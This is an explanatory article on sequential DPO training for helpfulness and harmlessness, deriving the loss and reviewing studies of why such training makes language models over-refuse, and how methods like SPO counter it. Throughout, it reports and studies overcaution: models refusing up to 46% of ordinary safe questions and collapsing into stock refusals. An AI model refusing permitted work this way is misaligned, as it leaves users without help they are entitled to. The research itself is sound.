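# Sequential Preference Alignment for Helpfulness and Harmlessness: How Models Overfit to Refusals and How This Is Prevented

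## Sequential preference alignment and the DPO loss

Sequential preference alignment trains a language model on human judgments of its answers, one quality at a time, typically helpfulness first and then harmlessness. Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. In much of the research, each stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 technique that trains a model on pairs of ranked answers with a simple classification loss. A characteristic failure of training in this order is over-refusal, in which the model may decline safe requests after the harmlessness stage.

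### From demonstrations to preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). This product is tiny for long responses, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

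Pretraining on internet text gives a model knowledge and fluency, but does not make it reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so. Developers collect prompts with good written answers and train the model to raise the probability of each answer. Many small research models in this field were fine-tuned this way on the Alpaca data, which contains 52,000 instructions with responses. However, a demonstration shows only one acceptable answer, not which of two answers is better. Comparisons provide that information, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a judge prefers.

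The label depends on the judge's criteria. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines a response as helpful to the extent that it addresses the prompt with clarity, relevance and quality. A response is harmless if, read together with its prompt, it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and financial crime. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks, whether or not it explains why or offers an alternative.

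One example prompt asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a complete, well-organized answer. The same pair gets opposite labels, since B is preferred for helpfulness because it does more of what the user asked, and A is preferred for harmlessness.

Annotators can prefer the same response for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators ranked the warning higher on both dimensions. In another example, both responses are unsafe because they help a user break into a government database, but the annotators still had to choose the less harmful one.

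When a question is safe, a good answer and a refusal are both harmless, so the harmlessness criterion gives no reason to rank one above the other. Only the helpfulness label records that the refusal was useless. Over-refusal arises because a model can satisfy every safety rule by refusing everything.

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, rather than give one overall judgment, to spare them the confusion of weighing two conflicting aims. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Sequential Preference Optimization* that a merged label depends heavily on each annotator's own sense of the right balance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained preference models, which are networks that score responses as a human judge would, mainly on one quality and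 found that they did much worse than chance on the other. The two labels therefore conflict systematically, at least in that data, although a preference model trained on a mixture learned both.

Ji and colleagues compared the two ways of labelling more directly. They started from Alpaca2-7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. After training on single overall rankings, the model beat its starting point 88.6% of the time on harmlessness and 84.3% on helpfulness. With separate rankings for the two qualities, these win rates were 94.0% and 87.4%. The labelling may not explain the whole difference, because the two models were also trained with different algorithms.

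### The two main datasets

HH-RLHF is one of two public collections that supply much of the data in this field. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness halves with two versions of the same chat interface. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or for help with a task, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Harmlessness training on these pairs therefore has to treat the worker's choice as the rejected response.

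The three batches that Bai and colleagues describe contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in total. Each pair has only one label, and the helpfulness prompts come from ordinary requests while the harmlessness prompts come from attacks. In the harmlessness conversations, workers picked the more harmful reply, which then became part of the conversation, so these dialogues tend to get worse as they go on. Bai and colleagues judged this "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and advised others to let workers pick the better reply.

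Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Agreement between the two groups averaged about 63%, which is poor for a choice between two options. In a follow-up project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told workers to prefer thoughtfully harmless replies over evasively harmless ones. The researchers suspected that this change alone had lowered the harmlessness score of their earlier helpful-and-harmless model. Whether a curt refusal counts as the best harmless answer therefore depends partly on who writes the guidelines.

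PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, ranks the same pair of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues report 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels in 19 harm categories, and 166,800 preference annotations, some with separate rankings for the two qualities and some with one overall ranking. Llama-family models wrote the responses. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, under instructions to produce questions that a model should not answer, so safe questions are scarce by design.

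Its guidelines are far more explicit than Bai and colleagues' were. Annotators judge helpfulness by accuracy first, then by how much relevant information a response gives and how closely it follows the instruction. They judge safety separately, and a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. Two refusals can differ in helpfulness. If a user asks how to hurt someone with sulfuric acid, a model that declines and explains first aid for burns ranks above one that only apologizes. Annotators must name one response as the safer unless the two are nearly identical, even when both have the same level of harm, so the harmlessness ranking labels responses as preferred and rejected even when they differ very little in risk.

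The name PKU-SafeRLHF covers several releases. Lou and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, with 26,900 pairs. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a version with 10,000 samples alongside HH-RLHF. Both collections were therefore still in use four years after the older one appeared.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard way to train on preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses. DPO optimises the same objective without either step. The derivation below follows Rafailov and colleagues, in the order used in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*.

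It starts from an assumption about people. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one,

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

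Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives 0.88.

Next comes the aim of training. The model π should earn a high average reward without straying far from a frozen reference model, π_ref, which in ordinary use is the model after supervised fine-tuning:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses that π itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward odd text where the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

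This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of log π(y|x) − log[ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ]. The product in square brackets becomes a proper probability distribution once one divides it by its sum over all possible responses, Z(x). Call that distribution π_opt. The quantity to minimize is then KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). The second part does not depend on π, and the first is smallest, at zero, exactly when π equals π_opt. Hence

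π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model's probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e^5, or about 148. With β = 0.5, the same advantage multiplies them by about 2.7.

Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible response. DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

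r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains for each response is its implicit reward, β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response is the margin, m:

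m = β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

DPO then fits the language model to the labels like any classifier, by minimizing the average of −log σ(m) over the dataset. It needs no reward model and no sampling from the language model during training.

Each gradient step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−m). Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have a negative margin m and get large weights, while pairs with a large positive margin get weights near zero. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

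### One pair in numbers

In a helpfulness stage with β = 0.1, the preferred response to the earlier serial-killer prompt is the full answer and the rejected one is the refusal. We assume, for illustration, that the reference model gives the answer a log probability of −60 and the shorter refusal −20.

At the start of training, the trained model is a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Some steps later, the answer's log probability has risen to −55 and the refusal's has fallen to −35. The answer's implicit reward is now 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the refusal's is 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5. The margin is therefore 2.0, which lowers the loss to 0.127 and the weight factor σ(−m) from 0.5 to 0.12.

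With β = 0.1, the margin of 2.0 in the example took a combined shift of 20 in log probability. With β = 0.5, a shift of 4 would have been enough, which is why a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts. If the log probability of the answer had fallen to −65 and that of the refusal to −45, the margin would still be 2.0, even though the preferred response had become less likely. This possibility concerns critics of the DPO loss.

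### What changes in the second stage

Plain sequential DPO runs the same loss a second time, using pairs labeled for harmlessness and the model from stage one as the reference model. Dai and colleagues had already updated the reference model this way in their three rounds of RLHF, using the model from the first round as the reference for the second. Lou and colleagues use plain sequential DPO as a baseline and describe it as running DPO on each dimension "without considering previous alignments".

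With the stage-one model as the new reference, every pair starts stage two with a margin of zero, as if the model had no history with it. For example, the serial-killer pair might return with its label reversed, so that the refusal is now preferred. The stage-one model gives the refusal a log-probability of −35 and the answer −55, and these become the new reference values. The margin therefore starts at zero and the loss at 0.693. Measured against the original fine-tuned model, the margin would have been −2.0 and the loss 2.13. What the model learned about helpfulness now affects stage two only through the starting model, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting point.

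If stage two runs until the margin reaches 2.0, the refusal could climb back to −20 and the answer fall back to −60, which would undo stage one on this pair. A developer wants that for a request like this one, but for a safe question it would be over-refusal. The loss has no separate term that distinguishes the two cases, so the outcome depends on which pairs the data contain and how the model generalizes from them.

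In theory, the second stage should preserve the preferences learned in the first. Applying the closed-form solution twice gives a final model proportional to π_0(y|x) · e^((r₁ + r₂)/β), where π_0 is the fine-tuned model and r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. On a safe question, where answering and refusing are equally harmless, r₂ favours neither, so the answer keeps its full advantage from r₁. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version with an adjustable weight on safety, and show that the order of the stages does not affect the ideal result. These results describe exact optima, but real training uses a finite set of pairs and adjusts shared weights by gradient steps, and experiments have produced second-stage models that mostly refuse.

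Practice also differs from the derivation in where the responses come from. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model generates the responses that people then rank. Dai and colleagues came close to that by collecting responses from the latest model in every round. Researchers who run stage two on a public dataset instead use pairs that other models wrote, and the stage-one model might never produce either response.

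The argument for training in stages is mostly convenience. Lou and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is already difficult to run with one reward model and harder with several, whereas a sequence of DPO runs needs none. Wachi and colleagues stress flexibility. The helpfulness and safety data can use different prompts, so a developer can combine datasets from different sources, and each stage can have its own β or even its own algorithm. Some methods that train on both qualities at once require both helpfulness and safety labels for every prompt. A team that already has a helpful model can also add a safety stage without repeating the earlier training.

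Lou and colleagues, like many academic groups, train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and, for some of them, learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. Training therefore needs less memory, and each stage changes only a small set of added parameters.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Ordinary safety tests cannot detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything does well on them. Ordinary helpfulness tests can miss it too, because few everyday requests sound dangerous. Lou and colleagues, for instance, report win rates (the share of questions on which one model's answer beats another's) on general requests from the HH-RLHF helpfulness data and from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A win rate also does not distinguish a refusal from an answer that is merely worse. Measuring over-refusal directly requires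 borderline prompts, which are safe but resemble harmful ones in wording or subject. A typical example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard small test, with 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model could score perfectly on the safe ones by never refusing anything. With only 250 safe prompts, a model that truly refuses 10% of such prompts could score almost 4 percentage points higher or lower by chance, so small differences between training methods mean little. The prompts have also been public since 2023, so developers can train on them or on close imitations.

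OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. It has about 80,000 borderline prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to check that models still refuse harmful requests. Language models wrote the borderline prompts by rewriting harmful requests into safe ones, and other models screened the results. The large number of prompts removes most of the sampling error, but some rewritten prompts may still be harmful enough to justify a refusal, which the benchmark would count as a fault. The hard subset was selected from prompts that several leading models of the time refused, so refusal rates on it are necessarily high and do not estimate how often users would encounter refusals.

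Both benchmarks supply only prompts, so researchers still have to decide whether each response is a refusal. The simplest way is keyword matching, in which a script searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This produces errors in both directions. The reply to the would-be briber in Ji and colleagues' dataset declines to help, but it opens with a remark about the law and contains no stock apology, so a simple script would count it as compliance. The script would also count "I'm sorry to hear your laptop froze. Here is how to end the process" as a refusal. Missed refusals are more worrying for research on training methods, because a second training stage may change the style of a model's refusals as well as their number. A method that teaches the model to lecture and redirect could appear to fix over-refusal even if the model still declines just as often.

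A model judge is a second language model that reads the prompt and the response and classifies the result. Model judges catch polite evasions that contain no keyword. They also need a rule for partial refusals, such as a warning followed by half an answer, and research groups with different rules will report different rates for the same model. A judge that has had heavy safety training may classify a needless refusal as reasonable. Ji and colleagues measured agreement on a related task, labelling their safety data. GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 82.3% of the time and with researchers 86.2%, while project managers and researchers, the two human groups that agreed most, did so 88.2% of the time. Such a judge is nearly as consistent as a trained person, but its errors could explain a gap of only a few points between two methods, especially if it misjudges one model's style of answer more often.

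## How plain sequential training ends in refusals

An experiment by Lou and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that a harmlessness stage can make a helpful model refuse. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on helpfulness pairs for two epochs (full passes through the data) and then on harmlessness pairs for five. After each harmlessness epoch, they asked the model 200 safe questions from AlpacaEval and counted the refusals. They ran the experiment once with plain sequential DPO and once with their own constrained method, which adds a term to the second-stage loss to protect the helpfulness preference.

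| Refusals after harmlessness epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| Constrained method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These questions are everyday requests, not borderline prompts, so refusing 92 of 200 is a much more serious failure than misreading a question about killing a Python process. Both runs used the same β (0.1), learning rate and LoRA settings, so the added term is the most likely reason for the gap. The run with no refusals in 200 questions could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.5%, but that is far below the other run's 46%.

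### How far the result generalizes

Lou and colleagues had altered the training data to make the two preferences conflict. They replaced the harmless response with one fixed refusal sentence in 19.0% of the pairs, and they attribute the severe overfitting to this change (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *SPO*, the preprint of the same paper). They trained harmlessness first and helpfulness second on the original PKU-SafeRLHF-30k pairs, but reversed the order for the altered set, saying they wanted to prevent overfitting to harmlessness. That reason is slightly odd, since no later stage can then correct what the harmlessness stage does. Because they used the helpful-then-harmless order only on the altered set, they have no refusal counts for the original data in that order.

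The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "as an AI assistant" and by checking responses by hand. If they read only the responses the search caught, they would have missed refusals worded differently. This is probably a small problem for the plain model, which had seen one stock sentence thousands of times. Missed refusals are a bigger concern for the constrained model's perfect score.

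The refusal rate also does not rise steadily. With 200 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the apparent climb from 41.5% to 46.0% could be chance, but the fall from 62.5% to 30.5% is too large for that. Overfitting normally gets worse as a model sees the same data again, whereas this model was at its worst after a single pass. Lou and colleagues do not explain why, and they report only one run of each method.

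Other researchers have found milder effects with unaltered data. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran plain sequential DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helpfulness first. On HH-RLHF, the average margin on held-out helpfulness pairs fell from 0.731 to 0.228 during the harmlessness stage, a loss of about two thirds of the earlier gain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230. The two labels probably conflict less in PKU-SafeRLHF, since helpfulness training alone had already improved the model's ranking of the harmlessness pairs, while on HH-RLHF it had made that ranking worse.

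However, Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses and did not have the model generate its own. A model can rank a good answer above a poor one and still refuse, because a refusal may be more probable than either. Their results show that the second stage does not always erase the rankings learned in the first, but they do not measure how often the model refuses.

Wachi and colleagues, who did generate responses, trained a 7B model on unaltered PKU-SafeRLHF data with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety. The model lost only a little helpfulness on 129 harmless AlpacaEval prompts. They had tried a wide range of β values for the safety stage, so a collapse can be avoided, at least with some tuning. However, *Suan* (2026), which covers several model families and datasets, reports that DPO and two related methods frequently cause over-refusal. The problem therefore also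 occurs outside Lou and colleagues' altered data, but their 46% is not typical.

### A larger model

Lou and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the methods after two harmlessness epochs on the altered data. With 7B models, their constrained method beat plain sequential DPO on 81.5% of the HH-RLHF helpfulness questions and 78.0% of the AlpacaEval questions. It won on only 41.9% and 40.5% of the questions in two harmlessness sets, so the plain model had in effect traded helpfulness for harmlessness.

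At 13B the trade-off disappeared, and the plain model lost on all four sets. The constrained method won 81.5% of the comparisons on each helpfulness set, and 57.5% and 54.3% on the two harmlessness sets. Lou and colleagues report that the larger plain model always gave extremely simple but harmless replies. They think its greater capacity let it overfit to harmlessness faster.

A model whose replies are all harmless can still lose on harmlessness because of how replies are scored. For harmlessness questions, the final score GPT-4 gave was an average of safety, understanding of the user's intent and quality of language. A bare refusal does well on safety but can lose points on the other two. The 13B result is therefore evidence that the model collapsed into stock replies, and does not mean that its replies became more dangerous.

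It is unclear whether larger models are generally more prone to this. Lou and colleagues tested two sizes, which is too few to show a trend, and did not count refusals at 13B. They acknowledge that they did not test very large models. More capacity might equally help a model tell safe questions from harmful ones.

### Four artificial preferences

Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict, so a loss of helpfulness in stage two could be an unavoidable result of making the model more harmless. Lou and colleagues ran a demonstration with preferences that do not conflict. They took 10,000 samples from their training data and defined four artificial preferences, each favoring responses that contain a particular marker token. In the data for each preference, they added its marker to the preferred response. Each of the other three markers had a 10% chance of appearing in any response, preferred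 or rejected. A response can contain all four markers, so a perfectly trained model would always write all four.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on the four preferences in turn, for one epoch each. After plain sequential DPO, 99.7% of responses contained the last marker. Only 10.7% contained the first, 1.3% the second and none the third, so no response satisfied all four preferences. With the constrained method, the four markers appeared in 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3% of responses, and 50.3% contained all four.

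The labels in the later stages never penalized the earlier markers, yet the plain model almost stopped writing them. Plain sequential DPO can therefore lose a preference even when no preferences conflict and no refusals are involved. However, the pairs contained very few ideal responses. If the random markers were independent, only about one preferred response in a thousand had all four. Writing a marker is also much simpler than being helpful, so the percentages are weak evidence of how fast a model would lose a real quality.

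### Why the ideal second stage would keep the first

In theory, plain sequential training should not end in refusals. If both stages are optimized exactly, the final model is proportional to π_0(y|x) · e^((r₁ + r₂)/β), the same model a developer would get by training once on the sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards.

The rewards add because each stage multiplies the probabilities by an exponential of its own reward. Wachi and colleagues note that this depends on the KL penalty, because other measures of the distance between two models do not produce the exponential.

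*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives an intuition for the formula. The reference model is the prior belief, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. A second stage is then a second update, and if its evidence supports two responses equally, whichever was more likely before remains more likely.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses: a useful and safe answer, a refusal, and a harmful reply that the user would find as useful as the safe answer. Let β be 1.

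| | Answer | Refusal | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Helpfulness reward r₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability after stage one | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Harmlessness reward r₂ | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Probability after stage two | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Stage one multiplies the probabilities of the answer and the harmful reply by e², or about 7.39, and leaves the refusal's unchanged. This gives 3.69 for the answer, 0.20 for the refusal and 2.22 for the harmful reply. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.03 and 0.36. Stage two multiplies the probabilities of the answer and the refusal by e, or about 2.72, and that of the harmful reply by e^(−3), or about 0.05. Dividing by the new sum gives the answer a probability of 0.94.

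The safe answer is about 18 times as likely as the refusal after stage one, and this ratio doesn't change in stage two because the two are equally harmless. The refusal becomes slightly more likely only because the harmful reply becomes less likely, and the probability it loses is split proportionally between the other two. When a request has no safe answer, the same rewards give the refusal a probability of 0.83. So the ideal model refuses when it has no safe answer and otherwise answers. This doesn't explain why Lou and colleagues' model refused almost half of a set of ordinary questions.

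### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula assumes exact optimization, where each stage finds the best of all possible probability distributions. A real run takes a limited number of gradient steps, and Lou and colleagues trained only small LoRA corrections to the weights. Swapping the order of the stages gives a rough check on how much this matters, since order should make no difference at the exact optimum. Wachi and colleagues ran DPO in both orders and mostly got comparable models. But when the second stage held the model only loosely to its reference, training for safety first and helpfulness second did noticeably worse. They suspect optimization error or limits on what the model can represent, but say they have no definitive explanation. The comparison also didn't fully isolate the effect of order, because they used a first-stage β of 0.1 when helpfulness came first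 and 0.01 when safety did.

Another assumption is that the pairs cover all the responses that matter. Suppose the harmlessness data for the example prompt compare only the refusal with the harmful reply. The true rewards of these two differ by 4, so DPO reaches its lowest expected loss when the odds of a refusal against a harmful reply have grown by a factor of e⁴, from 0.09 to about 4.9. The ideal model, which gives the answer with probability 0.94, refuses with probability 0.05 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.01, meets this condition. A model that never gives the answer, refuses with probability 0.83 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.17 also meets it and has exactly the same DPO loss.

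The original objective distinguishes the ideal model from the one that never answers, because its KL penalty averages over everything the trained model might write. The KL divergence from the stage-one model is 0.40 for the ideal model and 2.56 for the one that never answers. DPO instead compares the trained model with the stage-one model only on the responses in its pairs, and no pair here contains the answer.

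*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves a general version of this point. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal model only under global coverage, which means that no candidate model can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does, for some fixed number C. Without global coverage, DPO can produce a model whose KL divergence from its reference is infinite, even though it is derived from an objective that penalizes that divergence. Reinforcement learning samples from the model during training and measures the penalty on those samples, so it needs the bound to hold only for models fairly close to the reference. The paper analyses a single stage of training. In a harmlessness stage, the gap in coverage is likely to be wide, since safe questions are scarce in a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF and many kinds of ordinary question may not appear at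 all.

Finally, the formula gives each prompt its own rewards, so that learning to refuse one request has no effect on another. In a neural network, all prompts share the same weights. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe what follows from this. When a model trains on response y to prompt x, the probability of the same response to a different prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K between the prompts:

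ΔP(y|x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how much the two prompts affect the same weights, and Lu and colleagues calculate it from the model's gradients. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and all three refused more than 20% of safe prompts that looked harmful. The similarity between these safe prompts and truly harmful ones was high from the start, and training did not reduce it.

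Refusals also spread to ordinary prompts. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. An early rise like this might explain why Lou and colleagues' model refused most after its first harmlessness epoch, but the hurricane question was a single example, and Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. Their models also saw 20 ordinary instructions for every refusal, whereas a harmlessness stage that consists mostly of dangerous questions has far fewer ordinary instructions to counteract the spread.

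In the three-response example, the model becomes more likely to refuse a safe question than to answer it once this kind of spillover adds about 2.9 to the refusal's reward. If it adds 3, the model refuses 52% of the time.

### Why refusal is the easiest pattern to learn

Spillover and gaps in the data explain how a harmlessness stage can affect safe questions. The effect takes the form of refusals, rather than, say, more cautious answers, probably because refusals are short and all alike, and barely depend on the question.

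Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured how similar refusals are. They gave 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts to two safety-trained models and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening for safe prompts accounted for about 1% of replies, while the most common opening for harmful prompts accounted for more than 20%. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information".

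They then fine-tuned a model to respond to harmful prompts in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt, or with a safe reply written for that prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them for new harmful prompts. It never matched the individual replies nearly as closely. Exact overlap can understate how well it learned those replies, since a good reply can use different words, but it is a fair way to compare the two fixed sentences. The model learned the refusal much as it would have learned any constant string, and it could do so without learning what made a request harmful.

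Gradient measurements support the same conclusion. On the same four harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found a gradient of size 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for the individual replies. A larger gradient produces a larger change in the weights. When thousands of pairs share one preferred sentence, as in Lou and colleagues' altered data, these changes are also largely in the same direction, whereas individual answers move the model toward different words each time. The sample of four prompts is small, and the measurements cover only the model's output layer. Still, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in DPO itself, where human-written refusals to which the model assigned low probability inflated its refusal rate, but refusals in the model's own words did not. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) likewise identifies the stock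 refusal statement as a significant cause of false refusals.

The length of a reply matters because a model writes one token at a time. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is very likely to follow. A small change in the probability of the first word or two can therefore replace a whole answer, which is why Lu and colleagues study only the first token. A useful answer may need hundreds of tokens that fit the question, and changing the opening is not enough to produce them.

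The harmlessness labels don't discourage the shortcut of refusing every request. On dangerous prompts where the preferred response is a refusal, a model that always refuses ranks the pairs as well as one that first checks whether the request is harmful.

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on formulaic refusals readily lost them when later trained on harmless material. The order of the stages therefore matters more in practice than the formula suggests. When Lou and colleagues used the original data and put helpfulness last, plain sequential DPO came close to the constrained method on helpfulness but did worse on harmlessness, where the constrained method won about 76% of comparisons.

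## The view that the loss must protect the earlier preference

In the second stage of plain sequential DPO, only β protects the helpfulness learned in the first, and it restrains every change equally, whether or not the change reduces helpfulness. Lou and colleagues attribute the collapse into refusals to the lack of a more specific safeguard. Their constrained method, Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), adds a term for the earlier preference to the later stage's loss.

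The best argument for SPO is that it weakens training only on pairs where the two preferences conflict, and strengthens it where they agree. Raising β would also protect helpfulness, but it would restrain training on every pair, including those where the safer response is also the more helpful one. SPO also needs no separate reward model and very little extra computation.

### From a constraint to a loss

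SPO starts from an explicit statement of what a developer wants from the second stage:

maximize E[ r₂(x, y) ], subject to KL( π₂ ‖ π₁ ) ≤ H₁ and E[ r₁(x, y) ] ≥ H₂.

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, π₁ is the model after the helpfulness stage, and π₂ is the model in training. The averages are over responses that π₂ generates. H₁ limits how much the model may change, and H₂ is the minimum helpfulness it must keep.

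The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a price and move it into the objective:

maximize E[ r₂(x, y) + α · r₁(x, y) ] − β · KL( π₂ ‖ π₁ ).

α is the price of helpfulness in units of harmlessness, and setting it to zero gives plain sequential DPO. In a true constrained problem, the threshold H₂ would determine α, which would be zero if the model kept enough helpfulness anyway and otherwise as large as necessary. Lou and colleagues instead choose α by hand, usually 0.1, so H₂ never appears in the loss. SPO in this form rewards helpfulness at a fixed rate but does not guarantee any particular level of it.

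The rest follows the derivation of DPO. The best model is

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^((r₂ + α·r₁)/β) / Z₂(x),

and solving for the harmlessness reward gives

r₂(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) − α · r₁(x, y) + β · log Z₂(x).

The helpfulness reward r₁ is still unknown, but if the first stage reached its optimum, r₁ equals β · log( π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π₀ is the original fine-tuned model. Substituting this and subtracting the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one cancels every term that depends only on the prompt. Two quantities remain:

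φ₁ = log( π₁(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − log( π₁(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) )

φ₂ = log( π₂(y_w|x) / π₁(y_w|x) ) − log( π₂(y_l|x) / π₁(y_l|x) ).

In both, y_w is the response that the harmlessness label prefers. φ₁ is how far the helpfulness stage had already shifted the model toward that response, and it stays fixed throughout stage two. φ₂ is the further shift during stage two, so it starts at zero. The SPO loss for the pair is

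−log σ( βφ₂ − αβφ₁ ).

βφ₁ is the margin that stage one produced on this pair, so SPO amounts to DPO with a fraction α of that margin subtracted.

### The effect on a single pair

The gradient has the same form as in DPO, but the weight on each pair is β · σ( −βφ₂ + αβφ₁ ). If the helpfulness stage favoured the same response, φ₁ is positive and the weight goes up; if it favoured the other, φ₁ is negative and the weight goes down.

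Suppose the harmlessness label prefers a refusal to a full answer, but the helpfulness stage lowered the refusal's log probability by 35 and raised the answer's by 15. Then φ₁ = −35 − 15 = −50. With α and β both at 0.1, the extra term αβφ₁ is −0.5, so the factor σ(−0.5) is about 0.38 at the start of stage two. For a pair on which the two preferences agree just as strongly, φ₁ = +50 and the factor starts at about 0.62. The agreeing pair therefore has about 1.6 times as much influence on the first steps as the conflicting one. In plain sequential DPO, the factor would start at 0.50 for both pairs, so they would have equal influence.

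The term also changes how large φ₂ must be to reach a given loss. Plain sequential DPO reaches a loss of 0.127 on a pair when φ₂ is 20. With SPO, the conflicting pair reaches that loss at 15 and the agreeing pair at 25. In general, the required φ₂ changes by αφ₁, or a tenth of the shift from stage one.

However, the term never reverses the direction of training, because the weight is always positive. The conflicting pair still pushes the model toward the refusal, and at any given φ₂ this push is at least 61% as strong as in plain DPO. SPO can slow the loss of helpfulness on a pair, but training on that pair never restores the helpfulness already lost.

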